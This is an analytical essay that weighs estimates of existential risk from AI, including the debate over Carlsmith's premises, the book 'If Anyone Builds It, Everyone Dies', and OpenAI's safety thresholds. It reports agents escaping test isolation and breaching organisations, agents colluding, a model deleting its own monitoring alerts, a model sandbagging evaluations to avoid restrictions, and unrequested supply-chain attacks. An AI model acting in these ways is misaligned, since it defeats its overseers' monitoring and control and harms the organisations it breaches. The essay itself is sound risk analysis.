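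A careful person can allow for the multiple-stage fallacy, but a commenter doubted that everyone in a survey would. A few overly low answers can lower the overall result.

### Does ruin or survival need everything to go right?

Some reviewers accepted Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got an overall estimate of 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%.

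Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later co-wrote a book about the danger with Yudkowsky, did not. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. His main objection is that the list makes ruin look like the outcome that needs many things to happen. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival is the one that does. He groups its requirements under three headings:

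1. The world gives at least one careful developer enough time, and a workable plan for using AI to prevent a disaster.
2. Researchers learn how to make such a system pursue the aims they intend, and spot every fatal problem early enough to solve it.
3. The organisation that builds it listens to warnings, can tell real solutions from fake ones, and doesn't leak the technology.

Soares thinks at least one of these will probably fail, and he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at more than 90%.

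Both descriptions can logically fit the same world. If a catastrophe needs six conditions, survival needs only one of them to fail. The key question is whether the failure of one of Carlsmith's conditions would really make humanity safe. If the first dangerous system does limited damage and people shut it down, that could stop the sequence leading to catastrophe in Carlsmith's model, particularly if the scare leads to better laws and safer products. In Soares's model, people have passed only one test, and another developer may be about to release a similar system.

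Multiplying Soares's requirements would risk the multiple-stage fallacy in the other direction, as he discusses himself. The requirements all depend on how competently people deal with AI. Suppose each of the three has a 40% chance of being met. If they were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that people prove competent and meet each requirement with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that they don't and meet each with a probability of 27.5%. Each requirement alone still has a 40% chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all three rises to 16%.

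Soares accepts that adding more requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites how the American government obstructed private COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. He also concedes that the requirements can partly replace one another, since a very good technical solution might make a well-run organisation less important. To the extent that they can, the chance of survival is higher.

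Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland would instead ask how it might reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Many developers may build APS systems one after another, and avoiding disaster with one doesn't guarantee avoiding it with the next. If the risk were 2% every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Lifland's own estimate of the probability Carlsmith set out to calculate was 30%.

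Carlsmith had already replied to part of this in his report. He points out that an argument with few premises can hide conjunctions, because each premise may depend on several things being true. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. In an appendix he shortens his argument to three premises. He gives 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restates the argument in terms of what would have to be true for humanity to be fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

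These are weak checks, as Carlsmith admits, because he had grown used to his six premises and chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones. Giving each version to different people who had seen neither would be more informative. Readers can also try both approaches themselves. Suppose someone gets 5% for ruin from Carlsmith's premises and then gives each of Soares's three requirements a 60% chance, conditional on the earlier ones being met, which makes survival 22% likely. The two figures add up to 27%, but the chances of ruin and survival should total 100%. The other 73% must be ruin by routes that Carlsmith leaves out, survival without everything on Soares's list, or a mistake in the estimates.

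## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: assuming great capability and weak constraints

Soares and Yudkowsky put their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with techniques and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. In the invented table of capability levels, a superintelligence had a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put that figure close to 100%. They don't say how soon anyone will build one, and they want governments to forbid it. In *The Problem*, research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, put the overall chance of human extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

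The argument has four main premises:

1. Capability: developers build an AI system that beats every human at almost every mental task.
2. Aims: the system has goals that nobody intended, and it can achieve them better without people around.
3. Constraints: physics, slow experiments, security measures and human opponents don't hold it back for long.
4. Human response: people don't stop the developers, or the system, in time.

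The book supports each premise with some direct argument and some analogy.

| Premise | Direct argument | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies want to build it, AI can speed up AI research, and physics sets no ceiling at the human level | Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons once seemed unattainable |
| Aims | Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in training | Evolution favoured people who had children, and people invented contraception |
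| Constraints | Computers are faster than brains and can copy their software in minutes | A cavalry regiment of 1825 faces a modern army |
| Human response | Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first one that could win | Engineers can't fetch back a faulty space probe, and governments learned little from COVID-19 |

The case for the capability premise depends least on analogy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the aims premise with an AI system trained to paint barns red. The system might come to care about red barns, but it might instead care about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these goals would produce a red barn in training, and the difference would show only in a new situation. The example explains why training can leave a system with unintended goals, but not how likely those goals are to be deadly. The book's argument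 for that likelihood is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the book relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. AI developers can pause to run tests and change course, but no engineer oversaw evolution in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the assumptions in their argument are likely, even though each is near the dangerous end of its range and together they look like a chain of worst cases. A critic has to show that milder assumptions are more likely, not just that these are extreme.

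### The story of Sable

Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI system that escapes the control of the company that trained it. Sable causes a pandemic and makes itself indispensable in fighting the disease. It eventually becomes superintelligent and wipes out humanity.

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the story about Sable "isn't a prediction" and warns readers not to fixate on one narrative. *Why did you pick this setup?* adds that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. It invites anyone who finds Sable implausible to write an equally detailed story that ends well.

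This is a reasonable way to use a story, since an improbable plot can still show that its ending is possible. But the details have to fit together, and reviewers doubted some of them. Kraus finds it implausible that the company would do no real safety testing on a system able to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, or that nobody would suspect an AI during a plague lasting years. AI in Context, a video producer, points out in its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Sable has several abilities the best models lacked when the notes were written.

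Not every detail favours Sable. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story deliberately follows an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, although the company could have simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Because the story mixes choices that help the AI with choices that hinder it, it can't be read as either an upper or a lower bound.

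Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, objects in particular to the assumption that Sable owes its power to a new technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more hardware. He says this moves the story away from a world in which many AI systems improve over several years and towards one in which a single system suddenly becomes dangerous. If the authors think such a technique is likely, he says, they should have defended that view at length, because it is where they and more moderate worriers disagree.

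### When the end is easier to predict than the path

I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* recounts how Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence with the example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. MIRI uses chess in the same way, since a player can be sure of losing to Stockfish, the strongest chess program, without foreseeing its moves.

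Yudkowsky and Soares also think that great capability makes the later steps nearly certain. A system far better than people at planning, research and persuasion would not need separate luck at each obstacle, because the same advantage would help with all of them. If three later steps each have a conditional probability of 98%, the probability of all three is about 94%. This arithmetic is sound, and a reader who refuses to go above 80% or 90% for any step, whatever the evidence, is making the mistake that Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast.

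The 98% is open to question. Physicists know that water molecules at that temperature can't stay locked in a crystal. Chess players have the record of a great many games, but the two sides usually start with equal pieces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns against a full set, a competent club player would beat it. Skill decides the game only when the starting position isn't too unequal, and the critics dispute how much money, machinery and access a superintelligence would start with, and who would be watching it.

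MIRI makes a similar argument about goals. It says most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so a superintelligence would probably have a fatal one. But developers don't pick a system's goals at random, because they train for particular behaviour and discard models that behave badly. The share of possible goals that are fatal is therefore not the probability that a real system has a fatal goal. That probability also depends on how well training works, which is the point in dispute.

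### Adelstein's five ways to avoid disaster

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and gives each a probability, assuming the others have failed.

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable aims | 70% | 27% |
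| Later research on alignment succeeds | 70% | 8.1% |
| People get a serious warning and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The probabilities multiply to 2.6% (90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%). Adelstein still calls a risk of that size insane. He adds about 8% for other ways AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, such as deliberate misuse.

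The total is most sensitive to the safeguards that Adelstein trusts most, because small chances of failure can increase by the largest factor. If later research has a 40% chance of success instead of 70%, its chance of failure rises from 30% to 60%, and the result doubles to 5.2%. If instead the AI is certain to be able to defeat humanity, the last factor rises only from 80% to 100%, and the result is 3.2%.

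His table also shows how much someone has to reject to agree with MIRI. Here the safeguards are removed one after another, with his figures unchanged for those that remain.

| Safeguards with no chance of working | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Ordinary training | 8.6% |
| Also later alignment research | 29% |
| Also a shutdown after a warning | 72% |
| Also human resistance | 90% |

A reader who thinks alignment is hopeless but otherwise agrees with Adelstein would put the risk at 29%. Reaching 90% also requires near-certainty that nobody will shut the system down and that it would win. Changing the estimates in the two alignment rows multiplies the risk by eleven, far more than changing the estimate of whether an AI could beat us, a question that takes up much of the public argument.

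### The reply from MIRI

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Adelstein in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He mainly accuses Adelstein of the multiple-stage fallacy. Adelstein knew of the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each step on the failure of the others. Harms doubts that Adelstein did so fully, because Adelstein also defends his figures by saying that each step is uncertain from the outside.

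Harms illustrates the flaw in that defence by supposing that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is sensible for that year. But giving every year 99% implies a 63% chance of ruin within the century. That figure comes from how finely the future is divided, not from any knowledge about 2093.

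Harms also finds specific faults in the five steps. Adelstein supports the step on later research partly with methods such as training models in many environments and reading their written reasoning. But that step assumes ordinary training has already failed, so similar methods deserve less trust. Harms would merge the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Merging them doesn't change the product, but someone who accepts 70% for each step might hesitate to accept 91% for the two combined. If they chose 80% instead, the product would be 5.8%.

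The step about warnings also requires several things to happen. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology almost permanently. Harms points out that at 80% each, the combined probability is about a third, not Adelstein's 60%. This change alone raises Adelstein's total from 2.6% to 4.4%. But Harms has just criticised this kind of calculation, and this one has the same weakness, because it treats the steps as independent. Governments that had already fought and beaten a rogue AI together would probably find a ban easier to agree on.

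Harms is more convincing on the last step. Adelstein thinks an AI might fail to defeat humanity because it would need to run experiments that people would notice. But the chain already assumes that people got no usable warning or failed to act on it, so being noticed should not be much of an obstacle.

Adelstein and MIRI disagree partly about what the risk estimate should measure. Adelstein counts a worldwide ban as a reason for optimism, while MIRI sees a ban as the way to survive, and the book's title concerns only what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Adelstein's figures put the risk at 2.9% once anyone builds superintelligent agents, and at 7.2% if nobody then shuts them down. Harms says that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds a superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's estimate is below 5% only if it includes the chance of a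 shutdown.

Neither set of corrections comes close to 90%. Combining a 40% chance for later research with a one-third chance for warnings gives 8.7%. Harms would put the figure higher, mainly because he has little confidence in training, but also because the chain leaves out some routes to disaster. For example, one rogue system might be enough even if nearly all superintelligent systems were well behaved, or people might gradually lose influence without any system attacking them.

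Adelstein's total would also rise if he allowed for errors in his argument, as Ord and colleagues advise. If there were a 10% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 50%, his total would be 7.3%.

### Alexander on chained assumptions

Alexander thinks it is reasonable to object that the case for AI danger depends on a chain of assumptions. Smarter-than-human AI might take many years to build, many more to spread through the economy, and longer still to become more powerful than people. Perhaps the danger is more than a century away, and safety research may have caught up by then.

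Alexander answers that it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare in the next decade, but he doesn't give a calculation. Three steps at 37% each multiply to 5%, and three at 25% each multiply to 1.6%, and neither set looks strange. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave lower totals without doing anything odd. His argument works better against someone who puts the risk below 0.1%. If smarter-than-human AI has even a 50% chance of arriving in time, the other two steps would have to average about 4.5%, which is a confident claim about events that nobody has seen.

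Alexander's estimate is below 25%. He puts MIRI's somewhere around 95–99%, although he and MIRI accept much the same basic case. They disagree about how sudden the danger will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone notices. Alexander has argued with them about why they expect this, and says he still doesn't really understand their reasons.

### Three unsettled questions

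Kraus reduces the dispute to three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

Kraus's main hope for alignment is that AI systems will help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus grants the difficulty but thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is both capable enough to be useful and safe enough to use. He needs only that possibility to dispute the near-certainty of extinction.

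He thinks a misaligned system might lose because other machines could watch it. Cheap, fast language models could read a powerful system's messages and memory for signs of scheming, and billions of capable AI agents might already exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that those agents might side with each other against us. They would then fail together instead of acting as independent checks, and whether they would collude depends again on how well alignment works.

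Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that these tests may reveal as little about the first dangerous system as tests on Earth reveal about a spacecraft near Mars. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sharp break. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, tests on one should be quite informative about the next. The argument for near-certainty therefore needs the extra premise that capability will jump suddenly.

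Another reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no preference for our survival could probably kill us. The reviewer wishes the book had spelled out and defended its later assumptions.

Kendiukhov (2025) argues in *The statement "IABIED" is true* that the book's thesis is true even if more than 95% of its specific arguments are wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems at once. Soares made a similar argument against Carlsmith. If nearly all the book's arguments failed, its conclusion could still be true, but readers would be left with roughly the estimate they had before reading it, and for most people that isn't 90%.

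### How much thinking can replace experiments

The constraint premise is the easiest to test, because some of it concerns ordinary physics and engineering. *Resources for Chapter 6*, also on the book's website, lists some doubts the book addresses, including how a system inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether a decisive lead in technology would take a long time to gain.

MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and who therefore fit about 200 years of work into a week. It concedes that their technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, since they would have to wait for experiments. If w is the share of research time that goes on waiting and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then

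overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k)

If k is 10,000 and a tenth of the original research time is spent waiting, research goes only about ten times as fast, so the scientists make about ten weeks of progress per week rather than two centuries. If they can cut the waiting to a thousandth of the original research time, the speed-up is about 900. Once thinking is very fast, the speed-up therefore depends almost entirely on how much waiting remains.

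*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that fast thinkers would work on reducing exactly this bottleneck. They could get more out of old data, run many tests at once, use simulations, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. The article cites the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. The late acceleration supports the argument. But finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is an overall speed-up of only 15%, and the article gives no estimate of how small w could become in a field such as biology.

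Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers choose one technology, state exactly what AI they are assuming, and estimate how long that AI would need to develop it. These estimates would replace a general impression of superhuman speed with figures that others could check.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy institute, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a counterexample involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, and asked whether the harm from each could reach everyone.

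The RAND team found that people would be hard to wipe out because they are numerous, widespread and adaptable. It considered extinction through nuclear war very unlikely, which fits the studies of nuclear winter. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach isolated groups, or something else would have to kill them. Even a plague that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people. Deliberate overheating of the planet was harder to dismiss, since nobody can move away from it, but it would require industry on an enormous scale. The team found no scenario that was conclusively an extinction threat, but it could not rule out extinction either.

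They also listed what an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Such a threat would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

The method resembles the safety proofs for particle colliders. RAND assumed the AI was hostile and asked whether physical obstacles alone would be enough to protect us. The answer was not a clear yes for any of these three routes, so RAND could not rule them out.

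Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of RAND's findings. They expect a superintelligence to use technology that people haven't thought of, so a list of known routes can't show the limits of what it could do. Their argument also doesn't require an AI that sets out to kill everyone. They think people might die as a side effect, for instance because a huge machine economy overheats the planet. In that case, the hostile aim on RAND's list would be unnecessary, but the ability to run an industry without people would be even more important. RAND's study also leaves out existential catastrophes in which people survive but never regain control.

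### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to how such arguments infer power from capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but can do far more because they have tools, knowledge and institutions. An AI system's power likewise depends on what its owners connect it to and allow it to do. On this view, developers can let capability grow while restricting access, monitoring what systems do and keeping the means to shut them off.

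Restricting AI systems would block a step that the worst-case argument takes for granted, but only if people actually do it. Alexander recalls that in about 2005 sceptics insisted nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI internet access, and Yudkowsky's side devised elaborate stories about how it might get access anyway. Companies then routinely connected their AI systems to the internet. MIRI adds that an AI buried underground without a network connection would be safe but useless, so its owners would have a strong reason to dig it up.

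Adelstein makes the same distinction using the mathematician John von Neumann, who was perhaps the cleverest person of his century but could not have taken over the world. Harms replies that von Neumann couldn't copy himself, travel over a network or operate thousands of machines at once. Harms agrees that conquest has always required money, labour and cooperation as well as intelligence, but sees no reason why an ambitious AI would lack them.

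Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at some tasks that matter for power, such as persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems are more persuasive than champion debaters, which is some evidence against this prediction, although winning someone over in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

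Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, had raised related doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). One concerns how much room there is for improvement above human level. No amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and nobody knows how many real tasks are like that. She also points out that humans came to dominate other animals by sharing knowledge across many people and generations, so the fair comparison is between an AI and all of humanity with its tools, including other AI.

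Her best-known objection is that the case for AI doom would also apply to companies. A large company can do things that no individual can, and it pursues profit, which isn't the same as human welfare. By the same reasoning, companies should have destroyed us long ago. The usual answer is that companies consist of people, who need air and food, can refuse orders, and don't think 10,000 times as fast as their customers. That seems largely right, but anyone who gives this answer concedes that superhuman ability and imperfect goals are not enough for ruin, and that the gap in ability also has to be enormous.

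Grace also doubts the aims premise. A system whose goals differ slightly from ours might produce a future that is slightly worse rather than worthless, and a system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to seize the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that small errors grow when something far more capable acts on them. That reply again depends largely on the extreme version of the capability premise.

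### The escapes of 2026

Most of these arguments predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

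In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the attackers mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them. Training had rewarded high scores, so this is the kind of unintended aim that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but it is very different from wanting to get rid of people.

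Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations since April because people had set up the tests incorrectly.

It is no longer reasonable to assume that a developer's containment will hold every time. But the worst-case chain also needs the escaped system to stay out and become too strong for anyone to stop. In July, people traced the agents and moved to contain them. These agents were also far from superintelligent, and they got out of test environments that better engineering might have secured. A far more capable system would find weaknesses that today's agents miss, but it would also face defences that developers had improved because of what happened in 2026. Whether capabilities or defences will improve faster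 is an open question. A count of past breaches can't settle it, and the count also leaves out any breaches that nobody noticed.

The developers' reaction bears on the premise that nobody responds. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic stopped some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported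 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

So people did respond, at some sacrifice to themselves, to incidents that killed nobody. Kraus had called it implausible that society would sleepwalk into superintelligence, and these events support him. But Adelstein's fourth step requires a worldwide shutdown that lasts until someone solves alignment, and these responses fall well short of that. The first pause ended within weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits on 29 September,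 but it is voluntary.

Harms's five conditions give a rough way to update on the events of 2026, which show that AI can do something frightening and that people can notice. Setting those two conditions to 100% and leaving the others at 80% raises the chance of a successful shutdown from 33% to 51%, and Adelstein's total becomes 3.2%. But this update depends on the assumption that a more dangerous system would be as easy to notice.

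Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. On the book's website, their answer to *Will there be warning shots?* is "Maybe". They expect any such disaster to come from an AI much less capable than the one that could kill everyone, and they doubt that developers would learn enough from it. After the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong and fix it because they understood the spacecraft. AI developers can add safeguards around a model without knowing why it misbehaved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers several possible disasters and concludes that there may never be one that leads to an adequate response.

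*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* says only "We can hope so", since extra time helps only if people use it. One sign of whether they are using it would be how long a developer takes to discover what its agents have done. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier. If that delay shrinks as agents become more capable, the premise that constraints are weak becomes less plausible. If it grows, it will be better evidence for that premise than any analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

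## Safety thresholds at AI developers: acting before the worst case is ruled out

A company that has just trained an AI model must decide how closely to guard it, usually before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Several companies rely on capability thresholds. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, test each new model for it, and add safeguards if the model has or might have it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

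| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack, given only a goal |
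| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Automates the research completely |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and even during development for a model rated Critical. Both ratings concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Harm on that scale is far short of an existential catastrophe, so even a Critical rating is only weak evidence about extinction.

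OpenAI wants its tests to show how much a determined attacker could get out of a model. It uses the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. In biology tests, it also counts a refusal as a success, so that refusals don't make the model look less capable. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

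### Passing every test and still not being dangerous

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that an attacker needs three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling at all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out the High level.

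As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 100 models are High and pass every test, and 20 of the other 80 also pass. A model that fails can be ruled out as High, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being High. OpenAI would apply safeguards to all 40 that pass, although half don't need them. A polluted site that fails a cautious first screen is in the same position as a model that passes these tests.

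A model can pass quite easily. One of the tests uses 15 simulated computer networks, and a model passes a network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 networks, and the model before it passed 8. OpenAI concedes that these networks lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. One network did lock out a model that set off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex got around this by finding a key in a log and deleting the alerts, but it failed after OpenAI fixed the oversight. It also solved none of the more realistic multi-stage attack challenges run by Irregular, a security company.

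Ruling out a danger also has a weakness, because it assumes that a dangerous model can't score low on the tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, the response is to find a test that overcomes the problem or to replace the measured score with a conservative upper bound.

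Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by acting early. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches the company's thresholds. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity.

### From ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI first acted on this kind of doubt in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High.

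| Date | Model | Level | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, treated as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out, treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Meets the threshold |

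The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised the first of these decisions in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. But the label is easy to misread. Fortune (2025) said it meant that ChatGPT agent could give novices meaningful help. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'", while the company's announcement said that it lacked definitive evidence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone who uses such a label as the first premise in a chain of worst-case assumptions is treating a capability that the developer couldn't rule out as established.

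The decision about Astra was harder, because Critical safeguards apply during development. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

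By 18 August, OpenAI was describing preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The same day, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company was therefore still working out its rules for the most dangerous level when it needed to apply them.

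The September decision rests on direct evidence of a dangerous ability as well as a failure to rule one out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI has published only a few examples, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about how far the ability extends.

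### What a test without safeguards measures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

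Such a test shows what a model can and will do once a barrier is removed, which helps developers decide whether the barrier is needed. If a simulated network also has nobody watching for intruders, the success rate should be close to the highest the same model could achieve against a similar real network. A later model, or the same model with better tools, could exceed that rate.

The 29.2% also depends on both inclination and skill, because the model has to attempt the attack and succeed. OpenAI ran tests in which a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Based on these and other tests, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. The institute's result suggests otherwise. Astra may simply be better at finishing the attacks it starts, or its restraint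 may not carry over to situations unlike the ones OpenAI tested.

For a simulated attack like this to become serious harm, more has to be true:

1. The model can reach real systems, either as a released product or from inside the company.
2. The classifiers and monitors miss the attack, or someone has left them off.
3. The people who maintain the software don't notice the tampering before others install it.
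4. The tampered software runs on something important, and the damage spreads faster than people can repair it.

An existential catastrophe would also require damage that is permanent and affects almost all of humanity. The simulation provides no evidence about that.

The first two premises are realistic, since both were true when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The four premises are also not independent. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills might get past the monitoring and isolation it relies on to track its other risks, and GPT-5.3-Codex deleted its own alerts in a test. The relevant probability for the second premise is therefore the chance that monitoring fails against a model with such skills.

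### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

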